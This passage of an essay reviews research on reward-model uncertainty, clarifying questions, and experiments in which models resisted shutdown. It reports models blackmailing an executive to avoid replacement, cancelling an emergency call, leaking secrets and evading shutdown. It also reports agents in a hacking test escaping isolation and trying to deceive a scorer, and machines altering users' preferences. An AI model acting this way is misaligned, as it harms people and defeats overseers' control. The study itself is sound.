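One remedy is an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models like the three Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. When the models disagree about an answer, its score is doubtful. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They compared three rules for combining the scores. Suppose the five models give answer A scores of 5, 6, 6, 6 and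 7, and answer B scores of 1, 9, 9, 9 and 9.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Lowest score | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Average minus half the variance | 5.8 | 2.3 |

Averaging favours B, which four of the models score highly. The other two rules favour A, because the fifth model's low score may reflect a real fault in B.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement to see when quality began to fall. In some tests they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved quality by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation in these tests, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced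 over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the trained model noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models and built five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the starting model. It preferred the summaries chosen by a single reward model 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90 per cent for one whose members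 did not.

Even the more varied ensembles shared some mistakes. In one set of human comparisons, only about 8 per cent of the answers were lists, but a language model trained by reinforcement learning against an ensemble gave lists about half the time. The ensemble's members agreed that lists were better, so checking for disagreement between them did not reveal the mistake. MIRI fears a similar failure in a machine whose theories of human preferences are all wrong.

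### What later reward models do with uncertainty

More recent methods often train one reward model to predict a range of scores. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) learned such ranges directly from comparisons and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from the score. The language model then improved for longer during training before its quality fell than it did with an ordinary reward model.

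It is still unclear which method of estimating a reward model's uncertainty works best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several and found none consistently ahead. Larger reward models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributed to overconfidence. The study did not use any of the models to train an assistant. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, write that current reward models still cannot signal when their scores are unreliable. They propose giving uncertain scores less weight in training and claim that this makes reward models' mistakes less likely to be exploited, but they report results only for predicting ratings. On the half of one dataset where their model was most certain, it explained 54.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, against 52.7 per cent for the best rival.

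Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules for ensembles are all versions or approximations of one formula. If $p(r \mid x, y)$ is the distribution of plausible scores for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the formula replaces it with

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p(r \mid x,y)}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. When $\beta$ is 1, answer A scores 5.8 and answer B scores 2.6.

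The language model still maximises a fixed function, which steers it away from answers whose reward is uncertain but gives it no reason to find out what the user wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise notes that designers model uncertainty about preferences while learning the reward, then discard it when they train the policy. Its proposed remedy, tested in grid worlds and on simulated robots, also gives less weight to uncertain rewards.

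In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent pairs of answers to a stronger language model when their reward model was uncertain which answer was better. This worked much better than sending the same number of random pairs. A robot in an assistance game would also save its questions for cases where it was uncertain, but it would ask the person it was helping, whereas Xu and colleagues' system uses another model, and only during training.

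### When raters want different things

More comparisons would remove some of the uncertainty that an ensemble measures, but not the uncertainty that comes from people wanting different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Comparisons record which answer each student prefers but not how much the choice matters to them, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

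Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward modelling combines such preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to the other answers. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers.

Suppose 60 per cent of students rank no mention of the grant first, a short mention second and a long explanation last. The other 40 per cent rank a short mention first, a long explanation second and no mention last.

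| Answer | Preferred to no mention | Preferred to short mention | Preferred to long explanation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short mention | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long explanation | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the short mention the highest score, even though most students prefer no mention. If the company had not included the long explanation in its comparisons, the answer without the grant would have won by 60 per cent to 40. Whether low-income students hear about the grant therefore depends on which other answers happened to be in the data.

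Distributional preference learning trains the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, and a wide distribution suggests that people disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which instruction each rater had followed. The text explained 89 per cent of the variation in predicted scores when they trained a model on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, and 53 per cent for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the method had detected an influence on people's choices that was missing from the text.

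They also tried prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The rate was 13.4 per cent for a distributional model that rated each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted scores. This model was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers (66.2 per cent against 68.2). These figures measure how the reward models scored answers, and a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently.

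This method measures uncertainty that a user can often resolve, which makes it useful for Russell's purposes. For example, a student can say whether she needs help paying for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the distribution to make the reward model cautious, but a designer could also use it to decide when an assistant should ask the user. Unlike an ensemble, the method does not measure uncertainty that comes from having too little data.

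### The assistant's own guess

An assistant might be uncertain about what users want even if its reward model was not. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, so a model trained on many letters should tend to assign realistic probabilities to both formal and casual styles. Later training can hide this uncertainty. In the earlier example, raters split 60–40, but after RLHF the model wrote formal letters 98 per cent of the time. The letters alone would not show whether the model still represented the split.

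Asking the assistant how sure it is may not help much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls language models "spotty at reporting their uncertainty". It also describes promising alternatives, such as training a model to put its uncertainty into words, checking whether its answers still mean the same thing when conditions change slightly, and examining its internal activity. To test objective uncertainty, researchers would have to apply these methods to the user's goal as well as to facts, because a model can be sure of every fact in a letter without knowing which style the user wants.

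### Training assistants to ask

Rating replies one at a time discourages clarifying questions, because a question's benefit comes later in the conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) therefore used a simulated user to train models on preferences that took the next turn into account. On question-answering tasks, this worked better than training on single-turn preferences, and models could also learn when a question was worthwhile.

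*CollabLLM* (2025), which aims to turn passive assistants into active collaborators, also looked beyond single replies when it tested a writing assistant on people. Users rated their last three exchanges from 1 to 10, and the guidelines for a good score mentioned follow-up questions that moved the document forward. Because several exchanges are rated together, the score can reflect what a question led to. It still measures users' satisfaction, so it could miss mistakes they have not noticed.

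Questions matter more when an assistant works alone for a long time, because a wrong guess can spoil everything that follows. *LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with some information missing. The agents have a tool for questioning a simulated user and are told to ask for missing details, but they must judge for themselves whether anything is missing. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the test has 285 such task variants, and models differed widely in how they sought clarification. An agent that asked had noticed a gap, but it might not have asked without the instruction to do so.

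In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), each programming or database task hides three to five obstacles that agents discover only as they work. Each obstacle requires a separate question. The test's main measure, Ask-F1, combines the share of obstacles that an agent asks about with the share of its questions that are useful. On a task with four obstacles, an agent that asks about all four but uses 20 questions, only four of them useful, scores 0.33. An agent that asks four questions, three of which are useful and cover three obstacles, scores 0.75.

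Reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved both parts of the score and made agents more likely to complete their tasks. This is good evidence that developers can train agents to judge when to ask. But Ask-F1 gives a question the same credit whether guessing would have wasted a minute or destroyed a database. A robot in an assistance game would take that difference into account.

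Such a robot would also choose when to ask. In Shah's example, it makes the pie crust first and asks about the filling when Alice comes home. Earlier tests of long tasks did not vary the timing of questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* examines when that timing matters. *AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, adds ambiguous tasks with protected information or restricted actions and tests whether agents respect the limits. These tasks come closer to testing deference, because an agent may have to forgo something that would help it finish.

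### What would count as objective uncertainty

An assistant may ask questions only because it has learned to do so when a request sounds vague, as people often do in its training text. One that was uncertain in Russell's sense would also consider how much a mistake would harm the user. If its best guess is wrong with probability $q$, a wrong guess does harm $L$ and a question causes inconvenience $c$, it should ask when $qL > c$.

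Suppose a user tells an assistant to rename or delete "the old drafts", and it is unclear which files she means. Answering a question would take her one minute. She would lose two minutes if the assistant renamed the wrong files, and 300 minutes of work if it deleted them.

| Chance that the best guess is wrong | Expected loss from renaming without asking | Expected loss from deleting without asking |
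|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10% | 0.2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 40% | 0.8 minutes | 120 minutes |

The assistant should rename the files without asking in all three cases, but ask before deleting them even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that it has misunderstood. An assistant that responded only to vague wording would treat the two instructions alike. Researchers could test this by varying how serious a mistake would be while keeping the request equally ambiguous, and then varying the ambiguity while keeping the seriousness fixed. If renaming the wrong files wasted five minutes, for example, the assistant should ask only when its chance of being wrong is above 20 per cent.

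The user's answer must also affect what the assistant does next. If an assistant asks which drafts she means but deletes the same files whatever she says, it has learned to ask questions without using the answers. If she doesn't reply, it should leave the files alone and get on with other work.

A model could still pass by following learned rules, such as always asking before deleting, which might fail in new situations. A harder test would give the assistant an unfamiliar tool with an uninformative name and mention only in its documentation that its effects are permanent. If the assistant asked before using this tool, but not before using an otherwise identical one with an undo button, a habit of asking before deleting would not explain the difference.

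## Do language models pursue human goals for themselves?

An assistant that asked good questions could still have goals of its own. If Russell is right that AI systems have picked up a drive to survive by imitating people, the drive should appear in models trained only by imitation, before any reinforcement learning. It should also resemble the human motive, so models would resist shutdown even when they have finished their work or when another system could do the work better.

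Russell relies on experiments in which researchers threatened models with shutdown or replacement. He told Sinha that in laboratory tests, a system given a choice between killing a human being and switching itself off had chosen to kill. The experiments show models resisting, but the reason is much harder to establish.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an email assistant at a fictional firm. The model could learn from the firm's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent this. In the main version, they also told the model to promote American interests and described its replacement as having the opposite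 aim.

The researchers then removed one motive at a time. In one version, the model had no assigned goal, and a better-performing system with the same priorities was going to replace it. Another version kept the conflict over goals but guaranteed that the model would stay in use. In that version, a competitor asked the model for confidential defence blueprints. The researchers ran each model through each version 100 times.

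| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking blueprints, with a goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The results from runs where the model faced replacement but no conflict of goals support Russell best. A model pursuing only the firm's goals should have accepted a better system with the same priorities, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86 runs out of 100. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that they had served the firm well, or that the new system might not really share their priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, and suspected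 a combination of causes.

However, seven of the 16 models blackmailed the executive in at most 6 per cent of runs when replacement was the only threat. All 16 had learned from human text, so imitation alone does not explain why some resisted and others did not. Models also misbehaved when their survival was not at stake. Every model leaked the blueprints at least once, although this could not improve its position at the firm. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and one leaked information once.

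Russell's remark about killing fits a more extreme version of the experiment, in which the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen and the model could cancel the call for help. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it in more than half of their runs. But the models faced both replacement and a conflict over goals, so the results cannot establish that any of them valued its own survival above a human life. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone over replacement alone but cancelled the call in 54 per cent of runs, so its assigned goal probably mattered more than any wish to survive.

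Anthropic called the lethal scenario extremely contrived. Its researchers also repeatedly adjusted the blackmail prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, so the percentages do not estimate how often models would do this at a real company. When it published the results, Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a simpler test in 2025. Models requested and answered maths problems one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

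Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable of the 13 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

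Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except get in the way. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt the test, varied the instructions and reached a similar view. It used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply.

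| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of 1,000 runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the two clearest sets of instructions. All three models complied every time when the shutdown order arrived after they had submitted their answers. This result counts against the models having copied a strong survival drive from people, because such a drive would persist after they finished a maths test.

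Google DeepMind's researchers did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They said that small changes in wording affected behaviour too much for this test to measure such a preference. They also tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than their own, which may explain why Palisade still saw some resistance.

A reader objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. He argued that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it achieve its goals, and comply only because it currently gives explicit instructions priority. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful act that might serve a model's goals. One of the researchers replied that the results showed only "narrow" reasoning about the task, not a general tendency toward self-preservation that training had instilled. The reader answered that this narrow reasoning was what worried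 him, because it would apply to many tasks.

Both were describing Russell's robot that resists shutdown so it can fetch the coffee. The shutdown tests therefore give more support to his older warning, about machines that pursue a task single-mindedly, than to his newer one about a survival instinct.

### Imitating people and imitating fictional machines

In May 2026 Anthropic said it now believed that the blackmail came from internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic's later training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the researchers thought Claude had most likely learned the behaviour from science fiction.

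Like Russell, Anthropic attributes the behavior to imitation, but it says the model imitates fictional AIs rather than the people who wrote about them. When a model is given the role of an AI under threat, it writes what fictional AIs do in that position. The blackmail scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, with a secret affair and a deadline.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the influence of such text directly. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying how much of the text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

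Their experiment is good evidence that pretraining text can cause bad behaviour, which Russell's argument requires. But the researchers got a large improvement by changing what the text said about AI, while leaving in the human ambitions and fears found in the rest. If models mainly copied people's desire to live, we might expect this change to help less. The scores measured misalignment in general, though, and self-preservation may respond differently.

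Supervised fine-tuning can also teach models to argue for their own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on single replies that objected to shutdown or replacement, then tested them in 36 conversations of up to eight turns. In one, a user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the company keep the model running through a migration, citing its accumulated knowledge of the system and the risks of the change. A judge model scored the conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation but found no refusal or deception. The researchers deliberately put this behaviour in the training examples, so the result shows that imitation can produce it, but not that imitating ordinary human text does.

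*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) argues that training on ordinary text is enough to make language models act to survive, because survival-oriented reasoning appears throughout human writing. In its experiments, models had to find energy in a simulated world and were not told to survive, yet all of them behaved in ways that promoted survival. The models may instead have recognised a familiar kind of game and played it sensibly. Some also gave up resources for the good of the group, or favoured reproduction to their own detriment. These are human motives too, so a model that imitated people would not necessarily put its own survival first.

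Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it said a scenario was real than when it said it was in a test. Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 500 times, asking the model to decide before acting whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the 107 runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the 324 where it said it was in a test. If models were only acting out a story, one might expect them to misbehave more when they recognised the scenario as fiction.

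This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting, but doesn't rule that out. A character in a thriller also believes the plot is real, so a model playing such a character might say the situation is real as part of the role. A model that noticed it was being tested might have dropped the role or tried to look good. Anthropic warned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

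### Reinforcement learning that rewards finishing

Training on tasks is a third source of resistance. If reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for finishing a set of problems and 0 for leaving it unfinished, a shutdown lowers its score only if it comes before the model finishes. The model could therefore learn to work around interruptions without having any desire to live. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming might partly explain their results. The paper concludes that no test so far has demonstrated a survival drive like an animal's.

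In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same test to versions of OLMo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. The test measured how often the model showed behaviour that would help with almost any goal, such as preserving itself, acquiring resources, deceiving people or resisting oversight.

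After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 25.0 per cent. It rose to 46.1 per cent about 200 steps into training on verifiable rewards, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent before this training to 22.4 per cent after it.

Russell can cite the first figure, because the behaviour was already common before reinforcement learning began. The later rise shows that reinforcement learning can make it more common, and the subsequent fall shows that this effect does not always last. Alparslan and colleagues combined several kinds of behaviour in one rate, so we cannot tell how self-preservation alone changed. The model they started with may also have learned from more than human writing, because fine-tuning data often come from other models, some of which may have been trained with reinforcement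 learning.

### What the agents at Hugging Face wanted

Most of this evidence comes from scenarios that researchers designed to threaten a model or a task, but researchers did not stage the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and an error had left many of the agents with impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

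METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found the following motives. An agent could have more than one.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
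| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI was not running such a check. METR used AI agents to classify the motives and did not have time to inspect the results carefully, but this motive was so common that it would probably still rank first despite moderate errors.

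Many agents also risked their own runs to get information for the others. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their systems or make their tasks impossible. One agent that still had a large budget worried about giving up its chance, but agreed because it thought it was already very unlikely to succeed. Another wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead.

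Neither agent reasoned as if it would do anything to stay alive. Their concern with scores fits reinforcement learning better than imitation, since reinforcement learning rewards high scores. Imitation could still have shaped the rest of their behaviour. They wrote about fairness, altruism and loyalty to their peers, and expressed great excitement when they discovered other agents, all of which is familiar from human writing.

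The sacrifices are weaker evidence against a survival drive than they appear. Ending a run does not delete the model, and many copies of it were still working. A model that identified with all its copies could lose little by giving up one run, whereas a person has only one life. Nobody had threatened to replace the model either, so the incident did not test how it would have reacted to such a threat. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants outsiders to examine, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misconduct.

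### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change one part of the training or the test.

| Comparison | If models copy people's desire to live | If models act out stories about AI | If models learned to finish tasks | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same test before and after reinforcement learning | Resistance comes first | Resistance comes first | Resistance appears or grows | Alparslan and colleagues, from supervised fine-tuning onwards |
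| Shutdown after the task is finished | Resistance continues | Depends on the scene | Resistance stops | Google DeepMind |
| Different pretraining text about AI | Little effect | Large effect | Little effect | Tice and colleagues, for misalignment in general |

*ShutdownMod* (2026) makes it easier to vary when the shutdown request comes, by inserting it at a chosen point in recordings of agents at work. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check that the request is genuine. An agent that wanted only to finish its task might postpone a shutdown near the end, but would have no reason to refuse one once the task was done.

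Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a pattern of activity associated with self-preservation to examine whether misbehaviour under threat comes from a stable trait. A lasting goal would be more plausible if weakening that pattern reduced resistance across unrelated tasks. If each scenario needed its own correction, Russell's earlier idea of modes that depend on the conversation would fit better.

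*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies what happens when reinforcement learning rewards misbehaviour, and includes a blackmail test. The test counts only actual threats to the person, not cases where a model considers a threat but does not make it. Reinforcement learning that rewards honest work needs a similar test. Comparing the two would show whether the pressure to succeed is enough to produce blackmail, or whether the training must reward bad behaviour.

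The most direct test of Russell's claim would use a model that has only been pretrained, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Researchers could give the model two versions of a story to continue, one in which an AI system learns that a firm will replace it that afternoon, and one in which a human employee learns that the firm will dismiss him. If the model wrote blackmail mostly into the AI's version, it would probably have learned the behaviour from stories about machines. If it wrote blackmail equally often into both, human motives would be the more likely source. Researchers could then repeat the test after each later stage of training, and check whether the assistant still behaved like the character when it had real tools and no story to continue.

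## What if the machine can change what people want?

A machine with no goals of its own could still fail the people it serves, because it can satisfy a preference either by changing the world or by changing the preference. The assistance game leaves out the second possibility. A random draw fixes the human's preferences, $\theta$, before play begins, and the robot cannot alter them. RLHF has a similar gap, since engineers fit a reward model to judgements people made at one time, then train the language model against it as though those judgements would never change.

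In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that social media algorithms that choose content to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people to make their clicks more predictable, and that this may be adding to polarisation in many countries. Those algorithms pursue a fixed objective, so his criticism of the standard model applies to them. A harder case is a machine that aims only to satisfy people's preferences but still gains by changing them.

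### A decision process in which preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, describe this case mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between states and one fixed function gives the reward. Their dynamic-reward version has states, actions and a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, as an assistance game does. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ has a reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ that depends on the current state $s$, the machine's action $a$ and the next state $s'$.

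In an assistance game, the transition probabilities cover only the state of the world. In Carroll and colleagues' model, they take the form $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ and also cover the reward parameter $\theta$, so an action can change the person as well as her surroundings. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ stand for anything in a person's mind that affects how she rates events, including her beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards cannot cleanly separate these from preferences.

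Each reward function can rate any event, even one that happens when the person has a different $\theta$. A sober person, for example, can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk. If one policy is best according to every $\theta$ that the person could come to have, the machine can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

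They assume that the machine already knows all these reward functions and exactly how its actions change them. Their problem therefore remains even when the machine has no uncertainty, and asking people more questions would not solve it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is a man named Bob and a machine that, at each step, either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views. The original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. The altered Bob rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100. Each version also applies his ratings to the other's life, so the original Bob would not want his altered self to be shown conspiracy theories, even though that self believes them.

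| Whose ratings count over three steps | Influence Bob at every step | Do nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's ratings at each step, as he is then | +100 | +30 |
| The original Bob's ratings throughout | −300 | +30 |
| The altered Bob's ratings throughout | +300 | −300 |

The first row adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Influence loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later step. Over two steps it totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but it is ahead from the third step on. Over ten steps, influence totals 800 and leaving him alone totals 100. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time score people in much the same way, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

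They also prove a general result for changes that nobody can undo. If a person's average rating after the change would be higher than the best average without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change. For example, if a change lost 1,000 points at the start but raised someone's ratings from 10 to 11 a day, the gains would make up for the loss in under three years.

Making the machine plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A news feed optimized only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though it makes people distrust the feed later. YouTube explored recommendation systems that plan further ahead, partly to avoid this.

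An off switch gives Bob some protection. If the machine had to explain what the material would do to him and then ask permission, the original Bob would refuse. But if it changed him gradually, without explaining, he would soon want it to continue and would say so when asked. In the off-switch game, a person's permission is evidence that an action is good for him, but here the machine can produce that permission by changing what he wants.

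### Scoring by the preferences Bob started with

The obvious correction is to use Bob's first set of preferences throughout, which would keep the machine from turning him into a conspiracy theorist if he wasn't one when engineers learned those preferences. If he already was one, the machine would keep showing him the material and would draw him back in if he lost interest.

Carroll and colleagues describe an effect they call reward lock-in. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns its reward model from a user who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining on new feedback might not help, because the chatbot would have kept him in the same state of mind and he would probably ask for the same thing again.

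Acting on a person's initial preferences can also cause those preferences to change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek strongly wants to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. An assistant that scores his life by his original ambition will make him a poet and encourage him to remain one. A long assistance game could have the same problem, since a single $\theta$ has to describe the person at every step.

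### Eight notions of alignment

The total in the first row of Bob's table comes from what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time objective, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } 0) + R_{\theta_1}(\text{step } 1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(\text{step } H-1)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\theta_t$ is the person's reward parameter at step $t$. Using $\theta_0$ in every term scores everything by the person's initial preferences, and using $\theta_H$ in every term scores everything by the final ones. They compare these three objectives with five others.

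| Notion | How it judges the machine's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each step | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final | By the preferences the person ends up with | It pays to convert Bob even in a single step |
| Initial | By the preferences the person started with | Bad preferences become locked in, and Derek becomes a poet |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had at each step without the machine | Derek still becomes a poet, and the machine cannot aim at better preferences than he would have developed alone |
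| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, but the machine may not alter how they develop | In most of the examples, only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic | By current preferences, looking one step ahead | Clickbait wins, and an already altered Bob stays altered |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
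| Unambiguous improvement | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | If those preferences conflict enough, only doing nothing is allowed |

They say standard RLHF resembles the myopic notion because training considers one answer at a time, and the final notion because a rater judges an answer after reading it. An answer that changes her mind in its favor therefore gets a higher rating.

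The last notion is one of their own proposals. From the policies that pass its test, the machine must pick one that can't be made better according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. A maths tutor might pass, if a pupil would rate the lessons above no lessons both before and after taking them. Showing Bob conspiracy theories even once would fail, because Bob objects beforehand. A machine following this rule could never persuade people out of a belief they would defend while they held it, however harmful the belief was.

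Three of the notions also require designers to say what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. That is easy for a personal trainer who can stay silent, but a news feed has to show people something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why adding preferences to the state does not settle the matter

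An engineer might try to restore a single objective by treating Bob's $\theta$ as part of the state of the world and writing a reward function that depends on it, but the engineer would still have to decide whose judgement counts. The reward function needs a number for the step that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which Bob rates at −100 before it happens and +100 afterwards. If the engineer always uses the rating Bob gives before each step, the result is the real-time objective, which rewards converting him.

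Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can turn any of these scoring rules into an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward by storing the whole history in the state. The proof takes the rule as given, so it doesn't help designers choose one.

Another of their examples suggests that the choice cannot be made from the numbers alone. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 when tired and +100 once energised, and the rest of the numbers match Bob's exactly. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, although some would find the nudge paternalistic. A rule that used only the numbers would have to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model may leave out whatever makes the cases different, but doubt that engineers could include every such detail in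 practice.

Another possible defense of the real-time objective is that if Bob's ratings are right, converting him makes his life better. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding the ratings together assumes a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers dispute. The original Bob cannot solve the problem by giving more extreme ratings. If he lowered his rating of the first step to −1,000 to block a ten-step plan, the altered Bob could raise his ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

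### What models learn from users' approval

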